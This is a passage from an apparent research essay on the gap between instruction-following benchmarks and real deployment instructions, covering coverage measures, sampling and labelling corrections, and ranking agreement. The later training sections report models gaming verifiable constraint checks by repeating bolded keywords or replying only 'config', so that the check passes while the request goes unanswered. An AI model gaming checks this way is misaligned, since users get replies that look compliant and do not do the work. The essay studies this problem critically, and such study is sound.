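Prompts also change quickly. On average, each new version of Anthropic's published prompt for its Sonnet models added and removed a combined total of about 1,300 words, and the prompt is now about 3,000 words long. An audit that doesn't date its sample may describe instructions that operators have since dropped.

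A person does not necessarily write each instruction. Zarzycki found traces of a generator, a tool, shared text or an AI-assisted first draft in the instructions of a third of the repositories. The instructions of 11.5% of the repositories contained the opening line that Claude Code writes when it drafts such a file. These still count as deployment instructions because the agent reads them. They are weaker evidence of what programmers would ask for in their own words, although programmers had edited four in five sets of instructions after creating them.

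Finally, a collection counts each prompt once, however many people use the product. Suppose 99 custom chatbots have 1,000 conversations a month each, one general assistant has ten million, and only the general assistant has rules about tools. Those rules would appear in 1% of the prompts but apply to 99% of the conversations. None of these studies weights its prompts by use. The companies that run the models could do so from their own records, but an outside auditor can only report how the shares change under different guesses about traffic.

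## Measuring the gap between test and use

An auditor can label a test set and a sample of real instructions with the same types, then compare the share of each type in the test set with its share in the sample. The arithmetic is simple, but judging how far to trust the result is harder because samples miss rare types, labellers make mistakes, and the shares depend on what the auditor counts.

### Covered share, distance and score

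For each type of instruction, b is its share of the constraints in the test set, p is its share of the constraints in deployment, and a is the model's pass rate on it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Type | Test share (b) | Deployment share (p) | b/p | b − p | Pass rate (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | .40 | .12 | 3.3 | +.28 | .95 |
| Length | .25 | .08 | 3.1 | +.17 | .85 |
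| Wording | .25 | .05 | 5.0 | +.20 | .90 |
| Content | .10 | .30 | 0.3 | −.20 | .80 |
| Style and role | 0 | .15 | 0 | −.15 | unknown |
| Tools and process | 0 | .30 | 0 | −.30 | unknown |

The ratio b/p shows which types the test overrepresents. Wording instructions have five times as large a share of the test as of deployment, while content instructions have a third as large a share. Ratios can make trivial gaps look large, since a type that makes up 0.5% of the test and 0.1% of deployment also has a ratio of five. The difference b − p better indicates how much a gap matters.

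The covered share is the part of deployment whose types appear in the test at all:

covered share = sum of p over all types with b above 0 = .12 + .08 + .05 + .30 = .55

So 45% of the constraints in this deployment belong to types that the test never includes.

This measure is generous, because one test item is enough for a type to count as covered. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) study sensors that recognise activities such as walking, and treat a situation as supported only if it appears in the data at least a chosen number of times. An auditor can set a similar minimum for test items. If the invented test has 100 constraints and the minimum is 20 per type, the content type no longer counts as covered, and the covered share falls from .55 to .25.

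Total variation distance measures how far the two sets of shares differ overall:

distance = ½ × sum of |b − p| = ½ × (.28 + .17 + .20 + .20 + .15 + .30) = .65

The test's builders would have to move 65% of its weight to other types to match deployment. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts this weight twice, once as excess in some types and once as shortfall in others. A distance of 0 means identical shares, and 1 means the test and the deployment have no type in common. Adding one item each on style and tools to a large test would raise the covered share to 1 but leave the distance almost unchanged, so an audit should report both measures.

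The model's test score is its pass rates weighted by the test's shares:

.40 × .95 + .25 × .85 + .25 × .90 + .10 × .80 = .898

Its pass rate in deployment would use p in place of b. Subtracting one from the other gives the score difference:

score difference = sum of (b − p) × a

A positive result means that the test overstates how well the model would do in deployment. The formula requires a pass rate for every type, and this test has none for style or tools. If both pass rates were .70, the deployment rate would be .782 and the difference just under 12 points.

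### Reweighting and bounds

Without those two pass rates, an auditor can still reweight the types that the test covers. Multiplying each type's pass rate by its deployment share and adding the results gives .467. Dividing that by .55, the share of deployment that the test covers, gives .849, about five points below the test score. The drop comes mostly from content, the model's weakest tested type, which makes up 10% of the test but more than half of the deployment share that the test covers.

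The .849 applies only to that covered part. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into a supported and an unsupported part, and the same split gives limits for the whole deployment:

- If the model fails every untested constraint, its overall rate is .467.
- If it satisfies every untested constraint, its overall rate is .467 + .45 = .917.

The range from .467 to .917 is wide, but the test score of .898 is near the top of it. To do that well in deployment, the model would have to satisfy about 96% of the style and tool constraints, which nobody has tested. That is a higher rate than it achieves on any type in the test. The test score therefore probably overstates how well the model would do in deployment.

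Auditors can narrow the range if they can justify an assumption about the untested types. If the pass rate on those types is between .50 and .90, the overall rate is between .692 and .872. Auditors should report the assumption next to the result, because the narrowing depends entirely on it.

A large distance can produce only a small error in the score. If a model has the same pass rate on every type, any mix of types gives the same score. The score difference can't exceed the distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates. If all six pass rates in the example lay between .80 and .95, the difference could be at most .65 × .15, or about 10 points. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found this pattern in 19 language-model benchmarks. Cutting back overrepresented subject areas changed the overall scores substantially where models' performance was uneven across areas, but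 much less where it was even.

Reweighting also makes a score less precise. Suppose the invented test has 100 independent constraints. Only 10 of them concern content, and passing 8 of those 10 is compatible with a true pass rate from about .49 to .94. Reweighting gives these 10 items more than half of the weight, so the standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary if someone built the test again, rises from 3.0 points to 7.0, which is larger than the five-point correction. Few benchmark papers would include the statistics needed to see this problem, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

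### A comparison with real traffic

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, applied the distance formula to coding agents, using categories that describe tasks and users rather than types of constraint. They randomly sampled about 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code. They compared the coding sessions with 1,531 problems from three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models resolve reported problems in software projects. Fixing bugs made up 67.4% of SWE-bench and 13.8% of the coding sessions that had a task label.

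The six calculated distances ranged from .23 to .79, depending on the categories. The distance was .23 for broad technical domains and .53 for the narrower domains within them. Splitting a category can raise the distance but never lower it, because an excess and a shortfall within one broad category cancel out. For example, too many JSON rules and too few citation rules can cancel out within "format". A distance therefore means little without its list of categories, and comparing two benchmarks by distance requires the same list for both.

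The measured distance also depends on how unlabelled cases are treated. About 48% of the coding sessions had no task label, often because they combined several aims or fitted no category. Programming made up 53.1% of the labelled sessions, compared with 100% of SWE-bench, which implies a distance of .47 for broad task types. Shi and colleagues report .72, which is what the formula gives if the unlabelled sessions are counted as a separate category that SWE-bench lacks. That figure is reasonable if those sessions are unlike SWE-bench's problems, but too high if many of them are programming tasks that the labelling model failed to classify. An auditor with many constraints under "other" should report the distance with and without them.

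### What a sample can miss

A constraint type that makes up 1% of deployment will be absent from a random sample of 300 constraints about 5% of the time, since .99³⁰⁰ ≈ .049. If a type never appears in n independent constraints, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its share at about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = .05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. So if none of 300 constraints mentions copyright, the auditor can conclude that copyright rules probably make up less than 1% of deployment, but not that there are none.

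Researchers use the same rule for side effects that were not seen in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that readers should also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for the effect. In an audit, thoroughness depends on the labeller. If the labeller recognises only one copyright rule in five, the true share could be about 5% even if the audit finds none in 300. If nobody has measured how many the labeller recognises, finding none puts no upper limit on the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) similarly argues that when judge models check AI agents for defects, a reported rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human data.

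Constraints from the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, so 300 constraints from 60 system prompts contain less information than 300 from separate prompts. In the worst case, all the constraints in each prompt have the same type, and the sample is only as informative as 60 independent constraints. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 5% instead of 1%, and the 95% interval around the covered share of .55 would widen from about .49–.61 to .42–.68.

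A bootstrap can take this into account. The auditor draws 60 prompts at random from the sample of 60, allowing repeats, and recalculates the shares. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the shares vary. It is important to draw whole prompts rather than single constraints. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method for comments on scientific papers, redrawing whole papers each time.

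Sampling error also inflates the distance. Even if a test matched a deployment perfectly, a sample of 300 independent constraints would by chance give a distance of about .05 with the six types in the example and about .17 with 54 equally common types. The example's distance of .65 is far above both, but a distance of .15 on a long list of types might not reflect any real gap.

The rule of three works for a type that the auditor has thought of. To estimate how much of deployment belongs to types that nobody has listed, an auditor can use the Good-Turing estimate, which is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample divided by the sample size. If 12 narrow types each appear once among 300 constraints, about 12/300, or 4%, of deployment probably belongs to types the sample doesn't contain. The estimate works because, if one constraint were removed from the sample, its type would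 be missing from the other 299 only if it was one of those 12. A newly drawn constraint should therefore have a new type about 4% of the time.

The estimate is unbiased or very nearly so, but *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) notes that its variance is extremely high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds no matter how common each type is. For a sample of 300 constraints, it guarantees only that the estimate will be within about 30 points of the truth 95% of the time. The error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing an error below 5 points would take more than 10,000 constraints.

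Good-Turing estimates need narrow instruction types. With six broad types, each one will probably appear many times, and the estimate will be zero. The estimates also describe only the collection the auditor sampled, so an estimate from leaked system prompts doesn't apply to private ones.

### Correcting for labelling errors

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula from two properties of the test. For an auditor, sensitivity is the share of constraints of a given type that the labeller marks as that type. Specificity is the share of all other constraints that the labeller correctly leaves unmarked. The formula is:

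true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller marks 30% of constraints as tool rules, with a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .90, the corrected share is (.30 + .90 − 1) / (.80 + .90 − 1) = .20 / .70 = .286. At that share, 286 of every 1,000 constraints are tool rules. The labeller correctly marks 229 of them and wrongly marks 71 of the other 714, for a total of 300, which matches the observed 30%.

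The correction is small here because the missed tool rules and the false alarms nearly cancel. They don't cancel for rarer types. If the same labeller reports 12%, the corrected share is only 2.9%, and if a type is absent, the labeller will still report about 10%. This matters a lot for the covered share, which depends on whether b is zero, because an imperfect labeller can make a type seem covered when the test has no items of that type. People should therefore check by hand the few items behind any small test share.

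To measure sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the constraints carefully, and the result is only as reliable as those labels. Edwards and colleagues give an example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

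The formula sometimes gives an impossible rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. Researchers often replace negative rates with zero, but a negative rate is also a sign that the specificity estimate may be wrong.

In the tool-rule example, suppose the observed 30% comes from 300 constraints, and the sensitivity and specificity come from 200 others that people checked. Edwards and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval of roughly .19 to .38 around the estimate of .286. Even this interval assumes that the constraints are independent. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* also notes that intervals from this formula are known to perform poorly. A bootstrap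 that redraws both the prompts and the checked constraints is a better choice.

Correcting for a labeller's errors on real instructions with error rates measured on the test set can create a false gap between the two. Suppose tool rules make up 30% of both, and specificity is .90 on both, but sensitivity is .80 on short test prompts and only .50 on long system prompts. The labeller will label 31% of test instructions and 22% of deployment instructions as tool rules. Correcting both with the test's figures gives 30% and 17%, so the test seems to overrepresent tool rules by almost two to one even though the true shares are equal.

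Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem with judge models that grade answers. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When this value is 0, the labels carry no information, and when it is small, slight errors in the correction become large errors in the result. For one judge grading biology answers, the value was .38 on one model's answers and .09 on another's. Using the same correction for both models can reverse which one seems better. An auditor should therefore check the labeller separately on the test set and on each kind of deployment text.

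When there are many instruction types, correcting each type's share separately ignores which types the wrong labels went to. If a labeller often mistakes style for content, each mistake lowers the style count and raises the content count. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes a method that uses a table of how often items of each true type receive each label. Researchers combine this table with the observed shares to form a set of equations, which they solve for the true shares. The solutions may be negative or not add up to 1, in which case researchers rescale them or search for the closest valid set.

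That method and the distance formula both assume that each constraint has one label. If constraints can have several, the auditor can correct each type separately. To calculate the distance, the auditor can divide each constraint equally among its types, so that a constraint with two labels counts as half towards each.

Pass rates contain errors too when a judge model grades whether a reply is warm enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for them. Without it, a comparison between types may partly reflect how accurately the judge grades each type.

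### Frequency, traffic or harm

So far, we have counted each constraint once. This shows what people ask for when they write instructions, so it suits a claim about instructions in general. It doesn't show how often a model will face each type of constraint, because one system prompt may be used in ten conversations and another in ten million.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates a similar difference with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge walk 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Counting each system prompt once is like taking the first average, and counting each conversation is like taking the second. Weighting by traffic estimates how often the model is likely to break an instruction in use. Ideally, it counts only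 conversations where the instruction applies, because a model answering a question about opening hours can't break a refund rule.

Weighting by harm multiplies how often a rule applies by the cost of breaking it. In the made-up shop, suppose the word limit applies in every conversation and breaking it costs the shop one cent in lost patience. The rule to hand over customers who report an injury applies once in 10,000 conversations, and breaking it costs $10,000. The two count equally as written rules, but weighting by traffic puts the word limit ahead 10,000 to 1. Weighting by harm instead puts the injury rule ahead 100 to 1, because over 10,000 conversations the shop has $10,000 at stake on that rule and $100 on the word limit.

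The choice can change the audit's main result. The table shows its effect on the invented test, assuming that tool and process rules apply in four times as many conversations as other rules and that breaking one does three times as much harm.

| Weighting | Question it answers | Covered share |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | What do people ask for? | .55 |
| Traffic | What will the model face? | .29 |
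| Harm | Where would failures cost most? | .13 |

Operators can count traffic, but deciding how serious a failure is takes some judgment. A bank and a games company would judge the seriousness of a wrong number very differently. For a rule like the injury rule, a minimum pass rate may make more sense than a large weight.

Weighting a sample can make labelling errors worse. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) weights online content by how many people see it. If a labeller does worse on the most-viewed items, error rates from an ordinary validation sample will give the wrong correction. The same could happen with system prompts, because the most heavily used products may have the longest and most complicated ones. The paper's remedy is to draw and weight the validation sample in the same way as the main sample.

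### Asking experts when there are no logs

A company that is about to launch an assistant has no conversations to sample, and an outside auditor may never get access to any. Both can ask people who know the work. Lawshe's content validity ratio, which dates from 1975, is a standard way to summarise their answers. Each expert rates an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, give the formula:

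ratio = (E − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts, and E is the number who chose "essential". The ratio is 1 if all the experts did, 0 if half did, and −1 if none did. If 8 of 10 support managers call refund rules essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6.

Agreement by eight of ten experts narrowly fails Lawshe's standard. The minimum content validity ratio for ten experts is .62, according to *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, so nine have to agree. The cut-off guards against random agreement. If each expert tossed a coin, eight or more of the ten would choose "essential" about 5.5% of the time, and nine or more about 1.1%. But failing to meet the cut-off would be a poor reason to leave refund rules out of a test for a shop.

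The ratio's main weakness is that experts rate only the items on the list, so it doesn't identify missing facets (Statistics By Jim). If the list consists of IFEval's 25 types, the experts can reject the comma ban but can't add the order look-up. It would be better to show the experts a list only after each has written down the instructions they would give.

The answers also depend on who the experts are. Software developers might call valid JSON essential and forget about tone, while support staff might do the opposite. The ten experts who rated personality tests for Milano and colleagues were graduate psychology students. An instruction type can also be essential without being common, so the ratio can't replace p in the formulas. It is more useful for deciding which types a test must include than how many items each should have.

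### Differences inside a type

A coverage audit compares the shares of each instruction type, so it can't detect whether a test's items are easier or harder than real instructions of the same type. Suppose length limits make up 25% of the instructions in both the test and the deployment. A model satisfies 98% of easy limits, such as "under 400 words", and 72% of hard ones, such as "exactly 40 words". If the test has equal numbers of each, the model scores 85% on length. If 90% of the limits in deployment are hard, it satisfies about 75% of them overall. The audit's distance for this type is still zero because the shares match.

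*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that every benchmark weights some difficulty levels more than others, and that users should check whether this weighting suits their purpose. It found that even benchmarks with hundreds of items have large gaps in their range of difficulty, and that a model's improvement within those gaps could go unnoticed.

Models score lower on reworded IFEval prompts, which suggests that phrasing also contributes to the gap between test and use. "Maximum 120 words" and "please don't send me an essay again" are both about length, but a model that obeys the numerical limit may misjudge how short a response the second user wants.

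The range from .467 to .917 in the invented example is correct only if the tested pass rates also hold in deployment. If the model satisfies 50% of real content constraints instead of the 80% it satisfied on the test, the bottom of the range falls to .377. The auditor can't detect this from the shares and has to run the model on some real instructions of the types the test already covers.

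## Whether the gap changes conclusions about models

A test set can leave out most of what people ask for and still rank models correctly, as long as the models that do well on the tested instructions also do well on the others. Researchers can check this by comparing how the same models rank on several tests. The rankings agree closely when the models differ a lot in overall strength, but sometimes barely agree when the models are similar in strength.

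### Why the gap might not matter

Lior and colleagues ran 14 models on WildIFEval and compared the ranking with the models' published IFEval scores. They used Kendall's tau, which goes through every pair of models and checks whether the two tests put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in the opposite order, ignoring ties. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if C equals D, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

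The result was 0.9, which means the tests ranked 95% of pairs in the same order. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so the tests disagreed on only four or five. Although the two sets contain very different constraints, the model with the higher IFEval score in a pair usually did better on real requests too.

However, tests that have little to do with following instructions gave similar results. Tau was 0.96 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; 0.93 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and 0.87 for HumanEval, a programming test. IFEval, at 0.90, had no clear advantage over MMLU, though the difference between them is only about three pairs in 91, too small to show that MMLU is the better guide.

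The likely reason is that the 14 models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The smallest models do badly at almost everything, so they rank last on almost any test. Similarly, a spelling test and an arithmetic test would rank a group of children and adults in much the same order, even though the tests measure different skills.

Lior and colleagues also ranked the models separately on each of their eight types of constraint. Most of these rankings agreed well. The persona and role ranking agreed poorly with most of the others, though it closely matched the style and tone ranking. The length ranking also agreed somewhat less well with the others, especially persona and style. The lowest taus seem to be around 0.6, which would mean that the two rankings order one pair of models in five differently. So even across this huge range of models,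 a test of word limits is a weaker guide to which models will follow instructions about persona and style.

Tau also doesn't measure how well the models perform. DeepSeek-V3 came first, but it and Llama 3.3 70B, another strong model, missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of tasks. A company can use a correct ranking to choose between models, but not to judge whether the best one is good enough.

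Nor is the agreement any evidence about tool rules like the made-up shop's order look-up, which neither test set includes.

### From above 80% to below 50%

The best-known evidence that the gap matters comes from IFBench, which adds 58 new types of checkable constraint to real requests. In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues reported that many models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. They concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's 25 types, meaning that they had learned those particular constraints rather than a general skill.

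But Pyatkin and colleagues also picked constraints for being hard, so some of the drop would have happened without overfitting. Their results support both overfitting and difficulty as explanations.

Evidence for overfitting comes from models trained on 29 other constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Adding more of IFEval's types raised the IFEval score but made much less difference on IFBench. Models also learned the particular numbers used in training. They did consistently worse when the test used a different range of values (for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test) than when the ranges matched.

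The variation in scores within IFBench is evidence that difficulty matters. Before this training, the model satisfied 45.3% of the counting constraints but only 7.0% of the constraints on words, such as using only words with a prime number of letters. All of these types were meant to be new to the model, so novelty alone can't explain the difference. To separate the effects of novelty and difficulty properly, researchers would have to write new constraints that are about as easy as IFEval's, or measure how well people do on both sets.

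The gap has since narrowed for some models but not for others. Alibaba Cloud published these scores with its Qwen3.5 model:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 70.2 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 | 70.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6 | 76.5 | 16.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 | 58.0 | 32.9 |

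Newer models' scores on IFBench still vary. When Qwen, Alibaba's model team, compared five models in August 2026, scores ranged from 62.2 to 82.8, and Qwen3.8 scored highest.

IFEval scores, by contrast, now barely distinguish models. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 96.7 in November 2026 for LFM3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. That is higher than any score in the table, but this small model probably doesn't follow instructions better than GPT-5.2 in general.

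### Rankings of similar models

The six models in the table are all strong, so their rankings can be compared without huge differences in model size affecting the result. IFEval and IFBench put 8 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order and 7 in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.07. Qwen3.5 is fifth on IFEval and first on IFBench.

Some of this disagreement is noise. With 541 prompts, an IFEval score of 93% has a margin of error of about two points either way, and four of the six models are within 1.3 points of each other. But noise can't explain all of it. In another comparison by Qwen, three models tie at 88.9 on IFEval but score 69.0, 61.5 and 51.5 on IFBench. The 17.5-point gap between the highest and lowest IFBench scores is more than four times its standard error.

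A third set of scores, from the Qwen page for the Qwen3.5-27B model, points the other way. Its six models are more mixed in strength, and IFEval and IFBench agree on 14 of the 15 pairs. Both of the six-model comparisons also include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so we can calculate tau for each pair of tests:

| Tests compared | Six strong models | Six more mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval and IFBench | 0.07 | 0.87 |
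| IFEval and MMLU-Pro | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| IFBench and MMLU-Pro | −0.07 | 0.47 |

In the mixed group, the two instruction-following tests, IFEval and IFBench, agree with each other much better than either agrees with the knowledge test. If their rankings were unrelated, a match this close would happen less than 1% of the time. Both tests therefore seem to measure something beyond general capability, probably skill at constraints that a program can check. Among the strongest models, though, an IFEval score does little to predict even that skill. With only six models, a few different choices could change these numbers a lot.

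IFBench scores also cluster sharply by model family, according to Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, quoted by Ai2. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku all scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus is far stronger than Haiku. This suggests that a developer's training methods affect IFBench scores more than a model's overall ability does.

Rankings can shift even when the types of constraint stay the same. When *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* required models to get ten variants of each IFEval prompt right, Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th place to 7th.

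### What happens when developers train on the checks

Developers can use a benchmark's checking programs in training as well as in testing. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several replies to each prompt, a program checks them, and the training makes replies like the ones that passed more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues did this to an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, using IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench:

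| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare a model's answers to ordinary requests with another model's. The trained Tulu's score on this test fell by more than a third, while its scores in mathematics and knowledge fell only a little.

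One of the published replies shows how this can happen. The prompt is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the reply must include at least 972 words, some highlighted sections, and keywords such as "implement", "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model keeps repeating the keywords in bold and never mentions a price.

The choice of test changes which version of Tulu looks better. The trained version scores higher than the original on IFEval and IFBench but lower on AlpacaEval 2. The rankings differ because IFEval and IFBench don't score how well a response answers the request.

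Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore the AlpacaEval 2 score by adding a second model that rewards good answers. The score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, losing most of its earlier gain. That gain may have depended partly on neglecting the request.

### Satisfying the constraint and neglecting the request

Yoon and colleagues, who found that added constraints lower the quality of models' answers, also studied whether training makes this worse. They first looked at OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three matched pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. OLMo's training also covered other skills, so this comparison alone can't show that the constraint checks made the answers worse.

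For a cleaner test, they trained five models themselves, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 95,373 prompts that each had one to five checkable constraints. They rewarded one version of each model only for passing the checks. Across these versions, the average share of IFBench constraints satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

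Quality fell most, by 2.05 points, on prompts where the model had failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed both times, so meeting constraints it had previously failed doesn't fully explain the worse answers. One prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code, without repeating any word more than five times. The original model passed with an explanation of the code, and the trained model passed by replying "config".

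Judge models often prefer longer answers, and the trained models wrote shorter ones, so the ratings may slightly exaggerate the decline. But "config" is a poor explanation even allowing for that bias.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a different reward. Before training, they had the model write one reply to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone, then measured the probability the model assigned to each reply, given the request alone. During training, a reply that passed a check got a bonus if its probability lay between those two values, and no reward if it lay above both. Without the upper limit, the models could have earned the bonus by repeating themselves, because repetitive text is highly predictable. With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59. Models can therefore get better at constraints without giving worse answers, although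 they improved less than when the checks were the only reward.

Commercial models show a hint of the same pattern. Surge AI, which runs its own tests of models, found that Qwen 3.8 Max improved on its predecessor mainly in structured constraints, professional instruction following and graphical reasoning. But it scored 990 on a test where experts grade real-world answers, down from its predecessor's 1052. On the usual scale for such ratings, the older model would win about 59% of head-to-head comparisons. Much else could have changed between the two versions, so this is weak evidence about the effect of training on constraints.

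### Scoring the task and the constraints together

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model can't do well by ignoring the task. Each of its 784 prompts asks for a document, and most give an outline with constraints on particular sections. For example, a document about the ice hockey world championships must have a section on their history that is in German, uses the word "tournament" at least three times and explains their origins. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament", and a judge model checks the content.

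Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and everything else for 90%. A reply that met every formatting rule but had no substance would score close to zero. The judge is far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human markers. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models and reported detailed results for nine. On prompts with an outline, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 0.96 and GPT-5 nano lowest at 0.59. On "flat" prompts, where every constraint applies to the whole document as in IFEval, both scored 0.71. Of the 33 pairs of models without a tie, 11 ranked in the opposite order on the two kinds of prompt. So whether an instruction covers part of a reply or all of it can change which model looks better.

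They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways. One used IFTrain, the 29 constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues published for training, and the other used LIFT-Train, prompts made and scored in the same way as the LIFT benchmark. The last two tests in this table use a wider range of constraints, which people wrote.

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
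| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training mostly improved scores on tests that resembled it. A model that nearly doubled its score at writing documents to a detailed brief gained less than a point on IFBench, and one that gained 16 points on IFBench did slightly worse on the two outside tests. Those declines were small, and LIFT-Train's gains on the same two tests were even smaller, so neither kind of training seems to have improved instruction following much in general.

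The replies themselves changed more clearly. During training on IFTrain, the median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18, while the reward stayed at its maximum. Training on LIFT-Train didn't cause this collapse, and neither did training on a version of it with only flat prompts, so the outlines weren't what prevented it. Rewarding the content probably prevented it, although the difference in prompt topics may also have helped.

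### The score can be too low as well as too high

The WildIFEval results suggest that a test that leaves out content and style is more likely to understate models' performance than to overstate it. Models did worst on length, next worst on format, and best on focus and emphasis, so a test with too many length and format constraints would give them a lower score than they would get on real requests. The LIFT results for newer models are similar, with leading models close to perfect on content and varying most on tables, lists, code and letter case.

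The scoring method may explain part of this. A judge can easily accept that an article "focuses on" the economy, but a requirement of exactly 300 words leaves no room for leniency. DeepSeek-V3 also judged the length constraints in WildIFEval by reading the replies, and judge models sometimes miscount.

Training on checkable constraints can reverse the direction of the error. Yoon and colleagues tested their Tulu model on ComplexBench, which scores four kinds of constraint separately:

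| Kind of constraint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Choice of words | 58.5 | 54.2 |
| Meaning | 60.8 | 56.4 |
| Usefulness and accuracy | 58.9 | 50.0 |

Suppose format and length make up 80% of a test but only 20% of real use, with the other three kinds sharing the rest equally in each. Training would then raise the model's test score from 53.0 to 55.0 while its score in real use fell from 57.8 to 53.9. The test would understate the model's performance by about five points before training and overstate it by about one point afterward.

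Overall scores also tend to overstate how well models follow instructions that go against their default behaviour. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents on 60 tasks, three times each, and scored rules of this kind separately. Every model scored lower on them than overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Some drop is expected, since a model can satisfy other rules without taking them into account. But the drop varied between models, so two with the same overall score could differ by almost four points on the rules that go against their defaults.

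Those are often the rules operators most need. Most models already sound friendly, so the shop loses little if its assistant ignores the line about a warm tone. But a model's habit of being helpful may well conflict with the rule against refunds after 30 days.

### Evidence from businesses

None of the work discussed here compares models' test scores with how often the models break instructions in live products, which would be the most direct check.

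Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, come closer than most to testing models on the kinds of instructions that operators give. They work at Yellow.ai, which builds assistants for businesses, and took 600 queries from its internal benchmark. Each model played one of five support roles, such as an IT support agent, with rules about scope, format, tone and procedure, and answered using extracts from a knowledge base. A judge model counted the rules each reply broke.

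Across 13 models, the number of rule violations ranged from 660 for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or from about 1.1 to 2.2 per query. That is a large difference for a business, and one it could not have predicted from the models' accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini both answered 86% of the queries correctly, but Claude had 731 violations and GPT-4.1 mini had 1,077.

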